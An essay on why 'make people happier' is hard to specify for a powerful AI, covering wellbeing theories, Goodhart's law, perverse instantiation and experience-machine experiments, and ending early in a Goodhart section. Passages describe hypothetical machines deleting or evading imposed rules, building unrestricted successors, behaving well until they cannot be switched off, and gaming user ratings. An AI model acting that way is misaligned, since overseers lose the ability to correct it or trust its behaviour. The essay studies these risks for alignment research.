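# Why the goal of improving human experience is hard to specify for a powerful AI

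## The goal of improving human experience and what specifying it involves

One of the simplest proposals for a safe and beneficial artificial intelligence (AI) is to give the machine the goal of making people happier and let it work out how. Critics, mostly machine ethicists and researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), object that nobody can yet state this goal completely. The quality of a person's experience depends on a great deal of psychology that a short instruction leaves out, and a powerful machine following it could produce a world that hardly anyone would choose.

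Improving human experience is an appealing goal for a machine because people want money, hospitals and economic growth for what these do for their lives. A machine that aims at wellbeing, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it, therefore seems to aim at the right thing. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) observes that every plausible ethical view holds that wellbeing matters. Some philosophers go further and accept welfarism, the view that wellbeing is the only value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* presents as tempting. *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of guidelines from IEEE, the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers, asks the makers of autonomous systems to adopt "increased human well-being as a primary success criterion", because profit and gross domestic product miss psychological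 and social factors.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes a recent version of this goal. It calls for AI systems that actively support human flourishing, a idea of the good life that includes health, relationships, meaning and character as well as feeling. But it also warns against systems that "treat well-being as a single objective to maximize", on the grounds that people should decide how to live their own lives. Besides this moral reason for caution, alignment researchers are concerned with a more mechanical argument, which starts from the effects of maximising any quantity.

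### Optimisers, objectives and proxies

An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on an objective, which is the quantity its makers built or trained it to increase. For example, a route planner's objective might be minutes of travel saved, so it searches for the quickest route. If that route runs down a rutted farm track, the planner will return it unless someone included the state of the road in the score.

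When people care about something that is hard to measure, they often use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for understanding. Once a school's funding or a teacher's job depends on the marks, teachers drill pupils in past papers, and marks rise without a rise in understanding. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses this case of "teaching to the test" to illustrate what social scientists call Goodhart's law or Campbell's law: the more heavily people use an indicator as a target, the less reliably it measures what they wanted. Even a carefully chosen proxy can fail this way, because the marks did track understanding under ordinary teaching, but the pressure to raise them changed how teachers taught.

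An objective that seems adequate for a weak optimiser can fail for a more powerful one. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* gives the example of an AI that optimises for happiness. Giving people a little more freedom can make them a little happier, so a weak optimiser might well do it, and an observer might conclude that the objective of happiness already covers freedom. A more powerful optimiser has more options, and if some of them raise happiness further without any freedom, it will pick one of those.

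In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) coined the term "machine superoptimizer" for a machine far better than people at achieving whatever goal it has. They preferred it to "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with other good qualities, such as honesty and modesty, and expect a very clever machine to have them. The definition of a superoptimizer includes none of these qualities. A superoptimizer with the goal of making paperclips would be very good at making them and would never decide that it had made enough. Muehlhauser and Helm were describing a hypothetical machine whose goal system assigns value to states of the world. They expressly set aside the reinforcement learning systems of their day, which maximise a reward signal, so whether the argument applies to AI systems now in use is a separate question.

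### What wellbeing might be

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. Each would give a programmer a different objective.

Hedonism is the theory that wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of suffering. It has seemed obvious to many people since antiquity, because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. It also looks like the easiest theory of wellbeing to turn into a formula. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and how long it lasts, so a life's wellbeing is roughly the sum, over all its moments, of pleasure minus pain. A well-known difficulty with that sum, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an oyster with some faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a fulfilled human being who died at eighty. The most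 famous objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give someone the experience of, say, writing a great novel while they lay plugged in and unaware of it. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want more than the experience. Hedonists have replies, and the encyclopedia's entry criticises the habit of dismissing their view after only a brief discussion of this case.

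Desire-satisfaction theory is the view that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. It can explain what is wrong with the experience machine, because a person who wants to write a novel does not get that by hallucinating it. The theory is popular today largely because economists found pleasure hard to measure and choices easier to observe. But people can want things that do them no good. Derek Parfit imagined an unlimited free supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning. An addict would satisfy a strong desire every day for life, but it is hard to see how that would benefit them. Some desire theorists respond by counting only desires about one's life as a whole, or only those that a fully informed person would have.

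Objective-list theory holds that several things, typically including friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys them. Critics find it elitist because it allows that something could improve your life while leaving you "utterly cold and uninterested" (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025). *AI Wellbeing* also raises the practical difficulty that a list doesn't specify how much each item counts. Desire theorists can weight each good by how much the person wants it, but list theorists need another source for the weights.

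In ordinary life these theories mostly agree. A good dinner with friends is pleasant, the diners wanted it, and friendship is on every list of what makes a life good. The theories disagree in odd cases like the drug and the experience machine, so people can spend a lifetime trying to make others happy without settling which theory is right. The question does have to be settled for an optimiser powerful enough to bring the odd cases about.

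The word "happiness" can also refer to either of two things psychologists measure, affect and life satisfaction. Affect is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. Life satisfaction is the person's overall judgement of their own life, usually given as a number on a scale. A mother woken by her newborn for the third time that night may feel dreadful and still rate her life nine out of ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in everyday speech usually mean a passing state ("you look happy today"), while researchers in positive psychology usually mean contentment or life satisfaction. It also judges that the field has not yet drawn its conceptual distinctions clearly enough. An instruction to make people happier does not specify which of the two to raise, and a policy could easily raise one while lowering the other.

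### Defining, recognising and pursuing

Writers on this subject use "specify" to mean at least three different tasks, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

Part of specifying this goal is defining wellbeing in terms a machine can use. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes a programmer who wants an AI to value possible worlds by how much happiness they contain. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. The programmer can define it as enjoyment of the potential in human nature, but then has to define enjoyment, potential and human nature, and so on down to mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Yudkowsky imagines a person trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the person corrects it, it suggests a human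 brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing simulation. The person objects that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the person's answers adds a requirement that the earlier ones did not imply.

Failure to define wellbeing is poor evidence that a machine cannot learn to recognise it. Yudkowsky argues that defining worthwhile happiness by hand would be at least as hard as writing a formal rule for recognising pictures of cats, which he treats as impossible. But computers learned to recognise cats from large numbers of labelled pictures, without anyone writing the rule. Heylighen argues that language models have already absorbed human values implicitly from the text they learned from. Yudkowsky's worry about learning is narrower and harder to dismiss. He worries that the examples may never include the distinctions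 that matter. If the happy people in every training example also have real friends, a machine cannot learn from those examples whether the friends need to be real.

Even if an AI could perfectly recognise what improves human experience, developers would still have to get it to pursue that. A confidence trickster may read other people's feelings accurately and use the knowledge to rob them. Laukkonen and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in machine learning, where developers may specify the right objective but the model learns a different one that coincided with it during training. So a chatbot's sensible account of a good life is evidence that it can recognise one, but only weak evidence of what it would do with control over somebody's life.

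### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument against the goal of improving human experience runs as follows.

1. The goodness of human experience depends on intricate psychological structure. The sections "Pleasure and wanting in the brain" and "Momentary feelings, memories and ratings as measures of wellbeing" test this against experiments.
2. Any workable specification, whether by definition, measurement or examples, leaves some of that structure out. The section on momentary feelings tests this for measurements, "Inferring what people want from their choices and reports" for data about behaviour, and "Teaching a machine to recognise happiness, and making it care" for learning from examples.
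3. A strong optimiser exploits what the specification leaves out. "What a machine told to maximise pleasure or satisfaction would do" and "Raising wellbeing scores by changing the person" work through the possible routes, and "What chatbots trained on user approval do to wellbeing" looks for a milder form of the effect in existing products.
4. The result is one that people would reject. "How leaving out one part of wellbeing can ruin the rest" examines this premise, including the thesis that value is fragile, so that a small omission can cost most of what people care about.

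If all four hold, giving a strong optimiser the goal of improving human experience, in any form people could now write down, would end badly. This does not mean that it is bad for an AI to take wellbeing into account, or that every AI system is a strong optimiser.

Heylighen illustrates the premise about omissions with the purchase of an ordinary product. The buyer may weigh its price, safety, looks, reliability, bulk and sustainability, and the list grows the longer they think about it. Even if the buyer stopped at 24 criteria, a program would still need a number for the product's elegance and a rule for whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or one and a half times. The criteria also may not simply add up. Heylighen adds that most of our values are implicit, so we could not list them if we tried. This argument is persuasive against explicit formulas but much weaker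 against learning from examples, which needs no list.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the premise about exploitation in a more mathematical form. If the world has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*, an optimiser will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a machine schedules an elderly man's sixteen waking hours. Let *x* be the hours he spends watching comedies, which reliably lift his measured mood, and *y* the hours he spends with his daughter, so that *x* + *y* = 16. If the score counts only *x*, the highest-scoring schedule is *x* = 16 and *y* = 0. The machine can arrive at this schedule without any hostility towards the daughter, because her visits use up hours and add nothing to the score.

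Russell's "often" is an important qualification. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concedes that his claim is not obviously true. It is likely to hold when a system maximises something and so drives the world into unusual states, but less clearly when the variables need only reach plausible values. A machine that had to schedule just four hours of comedy could leave the other twelve hours alone. But modest targets do not guarantee safety, as the post's title indicates. A machine that had to make the four hours as certain as possible would do better to keep the daughter out of the house, in case she interrupted.

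Heylighen rejects this part of the argument as applied to present systems, arguing that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from users' prompts. Heylighen also argues that a utility function (a formal measure of the value of every outcome) covering the real world would be physically impossible to compute. The point about drives is serious, although a user or a company can supply an objective that the model lacks. The point about computation doesn't seem to me to answer the argument, which is about machines that maximise an incomplete utility function and so don't need to compute a complete one.

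### Where the argument came from

Storytellers described the danger of badly specified goals long before computer scientists did. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* points out that King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and that he failed because he could not list every restriction on his wish in advance. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, finds the first version with machines in Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*, in which robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, a sentence quoted in Russell's (2019) *Provably Beneficial AI*.

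Wiener's advice assumes that people have a purpose they really desire and could check the machine against it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, doubted this. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) repeats the familiar warning that the more freedom we give a servant to choose the means, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. He adds that programmers deceive themselves when they say they know what they want and merely cannot express it clearly, as if they had an inner self with well-defined wishes: "The trouble is, we simply aren't made that way. Our goals themselves are ambiguous." Minsky suggests that if a genie offered us three wishes, most of us would use the first to ask what we want most.

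The sentence about ambiguous goals appears in a web version that Minsky had considerably revised. Another text with the same date, the "Society of Mind" version of the epilogue (1984), lacks the sentence but makes the same case against the idea of a self with "pure and unmixed wishes". Muehlhauser and Helm quote the revised wording in their fourth note, as an early discussion of their subject. By then Bill Hibbard had given the proposal a specific form, suggesting in 2002 that superintelligent machines should maximise human happiness, and Yudkowsky had attacked the suggestion. Muehlhauser and Helm argued partly from a thought experiment about an all-powerful "Golem Genie" that carries out moral instructions literally, and partly from findings in psychology and neuroscience about how little people know of their own motives. They treated the ambiguity of human goals, which Minsky had offered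 as an observation, as something that experiments could confirm.

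## What a machine told to maximise pleasure or satisfaction would do

In the mid-2000s the computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and their colleague Chris Armen built an ethical adviser called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham. They worked in machine ethics, which tries to give machines ethical principles to follow. The program uses a formula for happiness to apply hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that brings the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure to everyone it affects.

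### Programs that calculate pleasure

The user of Jeremy lists the actions under consideration and the people each one would affect. For each person the user then enters three numbers: the intensity of the pleasure, for instance from 2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant), how many days it would last, and how probable it is. Jeremy multiplies the three numbers for each person and adds up the results:

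total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

A machine told to maximise pleasure or satisfaction recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose Nadia has one free Saturday and can either take her grandmother to the seaside or help her friend Tom move house.

| Action | Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | Grandmother | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
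| | Nadia | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | Tom | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| | **Total** | | | | **1.4** |
| Help Tom | Tom | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| | Nadia | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| | Grandmother | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| | **Total** | | | | **0.6** |

Jeremy recommends the seaside. If Nadia had entered 1 instead of 2 for her grandmother's pleasure, the two actions would have tied at 0.6. The recommendation therefore depends on whether her grandmother would enjoy the trip very much or only somewhat. To answer that, Nadia has to know that her grandmother loves the sea, tires by three o'clock and hates to feel like a burden, and then reduce all of this to one digit. The Andersons argued that a program has some advantages over a human utilitarian, since it does the arithmetic exactly and is impartial, but the user still has to work out how each person would feel.

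The user also supplies the list of actions. Jeremy will never recommend slipping a euphoric drug into the grandmother's tea, because Nadia would not think to enter that option. A machine that acted by itself would have to come up with its own options and numbers.

Bentham's calculus included factors that Jeremy's three numbers leave out. Lander University's summary of the calculus includes how soon a pleasure will come, whether it tends to lead to further pleasures and whether it tends to bring pain afterwards. A bottle of gin and a long walk might get the same three numbers from Jeremy but differ greatly on the other factors.

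After Jeremy, the Andersons worked on programs that weighed several duties against each other. Their Philosophy Now article *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* points out that no ethical theory with a single principle has won general acceptance. One of the later programs, MedEthEx, advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. Its makers gave it the duties at stake, such as avoiding harm and respecting the patient's decision, and the program worked out how to balance them from example cases that ethicists had judged.

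In their 2009 survey of the field, *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguish top-down from bottom-up designs. In a top-down design, such as Jeremy, the programmer writes code that applies an ethical theory. In a bottom-up design, the programmer writes code that learns ethical behaviour from examples or rewards. Hybrid designs combine the two. In MedEthEx, for example, people supplied the duties and the program learned how to balance them.

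The Andersons insist that ethicists have to accept, whichever design they choose, that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine". They see this as a benefit to ethics as well as a burden on programmers, and quote Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest." A programmer has to specify what the machine should count as pleasure, whereas a moral philosopher can rely on readers to know roughly what the word covers.

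### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm ask what would happen if someone specified the goal precisely and gave it to a machine with enormous power. They begin with what they call the "moral theory merry-go-round" in philosophy. One philosopher proposes a theory, another finds a case in which following it would be repugnant, someone revises the theory, and then another repugnant case is found. This does little harm in a seminar room, but they ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that promises to return in fifty years for a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

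They call this the Golem Genie, after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly as it is told. In one modern version, a golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie has two properties that they also expect of a superoptimiser. One is superpower, the ability to reshape the world by methods so efficient that no human would have expected them. The other is literalness, meaning it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values and lacks the common sense people use to fill the gaps.

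The "machine superoptimizer test" is to imagine giving a powerful AI a moral theory and work out what it would do. Muehlhauser and Helm start with hedonistic utilitarianism and find that the outcome depends on how the programmer defines pleasure.

A programmer might define pleasure by human brain activity. According to one neuroscientific account, sensations are not pleasant in themselves, and pleasure is a "gloss" added to them by small brain regions called hedonic hotspots. A superoptimiser could then use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to add the maximum gloss to every sensation, so that stubbing a toe would feel as delightful as hearing a string quartet. Or it could alter our brains to attach the gloss to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground.

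A programmer might prefer a broader definition that counts any reward signal as pleasure, whether in a brain or a computer. Human beings would then be a very inefficient way to produce pleasure. The machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each raising its reward to the highest number it could store. Many AI systems learn from a similar signal, and *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that reinforcement learning implicitly brings a crude hedonistic ethics into AI. But the reward in such a system is a number, and the definition doesn't require anyone to feel it.

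A goal of minimising human suffering would be no better. The machine would look for a way to kill everyone painlessly, since without humans there is no human suffering.

The last of these outcomes concerns desire-satisfaction theory. Muehlhauser and Helm use "satisfaction" to mean that people really get what they want, not merely that they believe they have. They argue that the machine would score higher by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by arranging the world to suit everybody. A single person's desires often contradict each other, so no possible world satisfies all of them. Different people's desires also conflict: if two sisters both want to win the same tennis tournament, one will be disappointed. Changing the desires removes both obstacles and is easier than building a utopia.

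### Adding rules and limits

Forbidding each bad outcome may not help, because a machine could find another way to defeat the goal's purpose. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when a machine meets a goal's stated criteria in a way that defeats its purpose, and he shows how a machine could get around one prohibition after another. The legal philosopher John Danaher retells the sequence for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Told to make people smile, a superintelligent machine paralyses their faces into permanent grins. The programmers then forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When the programmers tell it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

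Human programmers miss such options because habit and upbringing filter them out before they come to mind. Someone planning to cheer up a friend thinks of jokes and dinners, not of paralysing the friend's face. A machine without those filters would compare methods only by their results and the resources they require.

Muehlhauser and Helm distinguish rules that a programmer adds outside the machine's goals from rules written into the goals. The machine would treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle, and could delete the rule's code or build a second machine without the rule. A rule inside the goals, such as "do not harm humans", brings back the original difficulty, because someone has to define harm. If the programmer defines it as pain in the nervous system, the machine could permanently anaesthetise people without breaking the rule.

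Bostrom argues that limiting the amount of happiness a machine must produce would not guarantee acceptable behaviour. A limit seems more promising than maximising, because a machine that needs only a certain score has no reason to go to extremes. But Bostrom replies that a sensible machine would never be completely certain it had reached the score, so it could always go on building instruments and computers to reduce the remaining doubt. A designer could tell it to stop at 95 per cent confidence, but Bostrom thinks it might still get there by a method that people would find unacceptable. Danaher admits that he does not know what to make of this reply. It shows that a limit is no guarantee, which is a much weaker conclusion than that a machine with a limit would probably do something terrible.

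Goals much simpler than happiness are also hard to specify. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) takes the standard example of a machine that maximises paperclips and asks what should count as a paperclip. Do staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap when used? The answers affect how dangerous the machine is. If a paperclip counts only when it has some chance of holding paper together, the machine has to leave some paper and some people to use the clips. Similarly, an objective that counted pleasure only when a person took it in something real would rule out the electrodes. A longer definition can therefore make a machine safer, but the programmer has to think of the right clause before the machine exploits the gap.

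Muehlhauser and Helm also doubt that bottom-up learning, in which a machine learns ethics from cases, avoids the problem. The machine may generalise from a coincidence in the cases, and a superoptimiser would soon create situations unlike any of them. They illustrate the first danger with a story about an army neural network that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs of a forest but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story may well be a legend, since Yudkowsky, who also uses it, could find no first-hand report. People who train neural networks are familiar with this kind of failure, but the chapter gives no example of it in a machine that was learning ethics.

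### How much the test proves

The superoptimiser test uses a method from moral philosophy, where one counterexample can be enough to reject a theory. In another post for the IEET, Danaher sets out the reasoning as two premises. The first is that if the best available moral theory has disastrous implications when followed strictly, a superintelligent machine that follows it will probably bring them about. The second is that the best available theories all have at least one such implication.

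He points out that the second premise cannot be proved for every theory. Muehlhauser and Helm agree, and list more than ten theories they had no space to test, including Kantian ethics and several kinds of virtue theory. They even favour a theory related to desire-satisfaction theory, based on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected.

Danaher's deeper worry is about standards of proof. Philosophers tend to reject a theory if it gives the wrong answer in any possible case, while engineers want to know what is likely. Demanding that a machine be safe in every physically possible world applies the philosophers' standard to a forecast, and Danaher leaves open whether that is fair. One defence he suggests is that a sufficiently powerful machine might be able to bring about any such world.

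A better defence, in the case of pleasure, is that a maximiser moves towards whichever possible world scores highest rather than picking one at random. Philosophers made the counterexamples to hedonism by imagining as much pleasure as possible with everything else removed, so a pleasure maximiser would move towards worlds like these. The outlandishness of a universe full of blissful specks is therefore weak evidence that a pleasure maximiser would avoid it, though it is better evidence that nobody will build one powerful enough to create it.

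Literalness is the more doubtful of the genie's two properties. Danaher says he knows too little about programming to judge it, but he cites the blogger Alexander Kruel's suggestion that developers would abandon a system that interpreted instructions so strangely. Since Danaher wrote, language models have become good at interpreting vague requests. A chatbot asked how to make a grandmother happy will suggest visits and photographs.

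Bostrom's version of the argument allows for this. The machine may understand that its programmers did not mean electrodes, but its goal is to make people happy as the code defines it, not to do what the programmers meant. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thinks it is incoherent for a machine to understand what they meant and disregard it. "Teaching a machine to recognise happiness, and making it care" examines his objection. Chatbots that only give advice mostly no longer take requests too literally, but a machine that searches for the highest score on a fixed formula still does, because its understanding of the request does not affect the score.

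### Experiments on the experience machine

Muehlhauser and Helm think our dislike of worlds full of pleasure suggests that pleasure is not the only thing we value. Nozick drew the same inference from his experience machine thought experiment, which philosophers have tested on people since 2010.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* compares Nozick's two versions of the thought experiment. In 1974 he offered two years at a time in the machine, while in 1989 he offered the rest of your life. He also added in 1989 that friendly beings from another galaxy would provide machines for everyone, so nobody had to stay outside to look after others. Most people refuse. Dan Weijers put the 1974 version to 79 people, and 84 per cent said no. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) used a shorter version, and 71 per cent said no.

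The refusals are hard to interpret because many people don't keep to the story. Weijers found that a third of the people who refused gave reasons the story had already ruled out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to their families. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality misread the scenario or added to it, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

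De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people were simply attached to the life they had. Psychologists call this status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the present state of affairs because it is the present one. So he turned the story round. A visitor arrives one Saturday to explain that, through an error, your brain has been in an experience machine all along, and asks whether you would like to come out. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that he asked undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy and used three versions, which differed in what awaited them outside:

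- With no information about their real life, 54 per cent chose to leave the machine.
- When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent chose to leave.
- When in real life they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent chose to leave.

A large majority did not stay in the first version, as they should have if people cared only about keeping what they had, and nearly everyone did not leave for Monaco, as they should have if contact with reality decided their choice. Each version had only 24 students, so the 13 per cent amounts to three people and the gap between 54 and 50 per cent to one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent and omits the prison, which makes the preference for the machine look far stronger than it was.

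De Brigard's reversal also created a new bias, since the machine was now the status quo. Weijers tried to remove it with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other permanently, and will not remember choosing. Of 82 people, about 55 per cent said the machine would be best for him, compared with the 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points of this roughly 40-point difference to removing distractions from the story, 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and another 12 to making neither option the status quo. Status quo bias therefore explains some of the resistance to the machine, but less than half.

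The Boris story still does not show that people value only pleasure, because his life in the machine is so much more pleasant than his life outside. Someone could think that reality matters but that this much extra pleasure matters more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, calls this position pleasure-weighted non-hedonism and finds support for it in De Brigard's results, where far more people chose to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. When Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people said that he should choose reality. Of the other eight, seven had either ticked the wrong box or assumed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

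Rowland gave participants no option to answer "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a mistake that severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices in writing, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The encyclopedia's other objection is harder to answer. When pleasure is equal, choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, so anyone with even a slight doubt about hedonism should choose it. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

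Some of what looks like attachment to reality is probably attachment to people. Weijers noticed that De Brigard's students would have lost everyone they knew by leaving the machine, even for a life in Monaco. In 2018 he asked 140 Americans recruited online to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine, and 42 per cent said that accepting would be best for them. When he asked another 101 people to imagine also that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, the figure was 68 per cent. Those who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept, though Weijers warned that he had not yet corrected for testing many variables.

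Preferring one's own family is hard to dismiss as a bias. We would not normally call a man irrationally attached to the status quo for refusing to exchange his wife for a stranger who is just as good company. De Brigard nonetheless again attributes the refusals to status quo bias and fear of risk in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning there. But many of those users go there to meet other people, whom Nozick's machine would not provide.

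When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A pill changes only how people feel and leaves them in the real world with their real friends, so this is some evidence that people object less to artificial pleasure than to being cut off from the world.

People seem to show the same preference in real medical decisions. *Nozick's experience machine and palliative care* (2009) observes that very many dying patients in terrible pain do not ask for sedation or euthanasia, which would end the pain. The comparison is imperfect, because sedation brings unconsciousness rather than pleasure, and fear or religious belief may keep patients from asking. Still, it shows that people facing a real choice will endure great suffering to keep something else they value.

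The experiments support a weaker claim than Nozick's. Many people would accept artificial experience if it were pleasant enough and their real lives were bad enough, and some of the refusals come from habit or misreading the question. But large numbers of people refuse even in versions that offer more pleasure, which a pure hedonist would always accept.

For a machine with power over everyone, a more relevant question is whether people would want the whole world to live this way. K. Inglis came close to asking it in *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine* (2021). In a study at a Chinese university, Inglis described a machine that gives a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world, and a future in which every sentient being is attached to one. Only 5.3 per cent of participants said this was a good future that we should want to bring about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy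 warns that people may have answered a moral question, or pictured boredom or squalor that the story excludes, so the result is weak evidence about whether pleasure is all that is good for a person. That is a fair criticism of the study as a test of hedonism, but of these studies it still most directly tests whether people would endorse what the Golem Genie does with hedonism.

### The hedonist's reply

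A hedonist can accept all of this and answer that people are mistaken about what is good for them. The experiments show what people value, and many people have valued things that did them no good. Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* starts from the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's experience feels. If this is right, the contact with reality that Nozick's readers wanted to keep could benefit them only if they felt the difference, and the machine is designed so that they would not.

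We also have general reasons to distrust our reaction to the genie's universe. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection has shaped some of our values in ways that make them unreliable guides to what matters. Ancestors who were content to lie on the ground in bliss would have left few descendants, so we would probably find the idea repellent whether or not there was anything wrong with it. But natural selection also shaped our liking for pleasure, so a hedonist who uses this argument needs an independent reason to trust that pleasure is good while distrusting everything else that evolution taught us to care about. Many hedonists think they have one, since the goodness of pleasure seems evident to anyone feeling it.

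Muehlhauser and Helm treat the clash between formal moral theories and our intuitions as counting against the theories. In a direct reply, *machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* argues that having to state an ethics formally is useful because it forces us to drop intuitions that stand in the way of a coherent ethics. We may also judge more clearly when a machine has to act, since people often reject a moral theory only because it would be difficult or uncomfortable to live by.

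If the hedonist is right, the test no longer shows that a universe of maximal pleasure would be bad, but it still counts against giving a machine that goal. The people who propose making everyone happier do not intend this outcome, and hardly anyone in Inglis's study would endorse it. An objective that produces something its designers never intended has failed as a specification, even if the result is in fact better.

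Hedonists also have to specify what pleasure is, and they have more to lose than anyone else if the definition is wrong. Under the reward-signal definition, the machine replaces humanity with trillions of simple programs that store large numbers. If those programs feel nothing, the universe contains no pleasure, which hedonists would consider a total loss. To avoid this, the programmer would have to know which physical processes produce feelings and how good each feeling is. Few hedonists would claim to know this well enough to get it right the first time, as they would have to, because the Golem Genie allows no corrections.

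### Testing and revising

People who build machines are most likely to object to that last condition. *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which includes Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, also has a chapter by Yudkowsky on "Friendly AI", his name for safe and beneficial AI. A short, irritated commentary by Colin Allen, co-author of *Moral Machines*, follows Yudkowsky's chapter.

Allen complains that Yudkowsky cites nothing more recent than 2004, although researchers had since published many books and articles on well-behaved autonomous systems, some with quite specific designs. He would have liked to know whether Yudkowsky thought any of that work was on the right track. Allen had first heard the chapter's story about the tanks more than 25 years earlier, and he finds its advice, to choose the right target and not to assume that a system will work outside the conditions it was tested in, about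 as useful as telling a stockbroker to buy low and sell high.

The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* is harsher, accusing most Friendly AI theorists of ignoring two thousand years of ethics. Neither criticism fits Muehlhauser and Helm very well, since they cite the Andersons and Wallach and Allen, and their argument begins from the long failure of moral philosophers to agree. The New Atlantis agrees with them on that point, since it also doubts that anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour in a robot without first solving ethics.

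Allen's more important objection is that writers like Yudkowsky jump straight to the superhuman machine without explaining how engineers would get there. Yudkowsky describes engineers as choosing a target and then using a rigorous theory to pick a design that meets it. Allen replies that they also adapt existing machines to new uses through repeated testing and refinement, which is far from guaranteed to produce the best result. The dangers would depend on the route taken. A superhuman machine that grew out of self-driving cars might fail in different ways from one that grew out of military robots, and explicit top-down reasoning might fail differently from learned behaviour.

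A serious objection to the Golem Genie story is that it assumes you give the genie one set of principles, once, and can never change them. A developer who releases a weak system, sees it do something strange and changes it is in a much better position, and companies have developed their AI systems through many versions.

The Friendly AI writers can reply that the method works only while people can see failures and survive them. Bostrom imagines a machine that behaves as its programmers wish until they can no longer switch it off, then pursues its real goal. Danaher finds the assumptions behind this scenario problematic because they imply that no amount of good behaviour would count as evidence of safety.

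Testing can also fail when the machine isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers must be able to recognise a bad result before they can revise a system, and the obvious way to check a machine meant to make people happy is to ask users to rate their happiness. Developers who rely on those ratings will keep whichever version gets the highest ones, even if it has only learned to influence how users respond.

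## How leaving out one part of wellbeing can ruin the rest

If developers keep whichever version of a system gets the highest happiness ratings, the ratings become a target and Goodhart's law applies. The law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary economics in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording it and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

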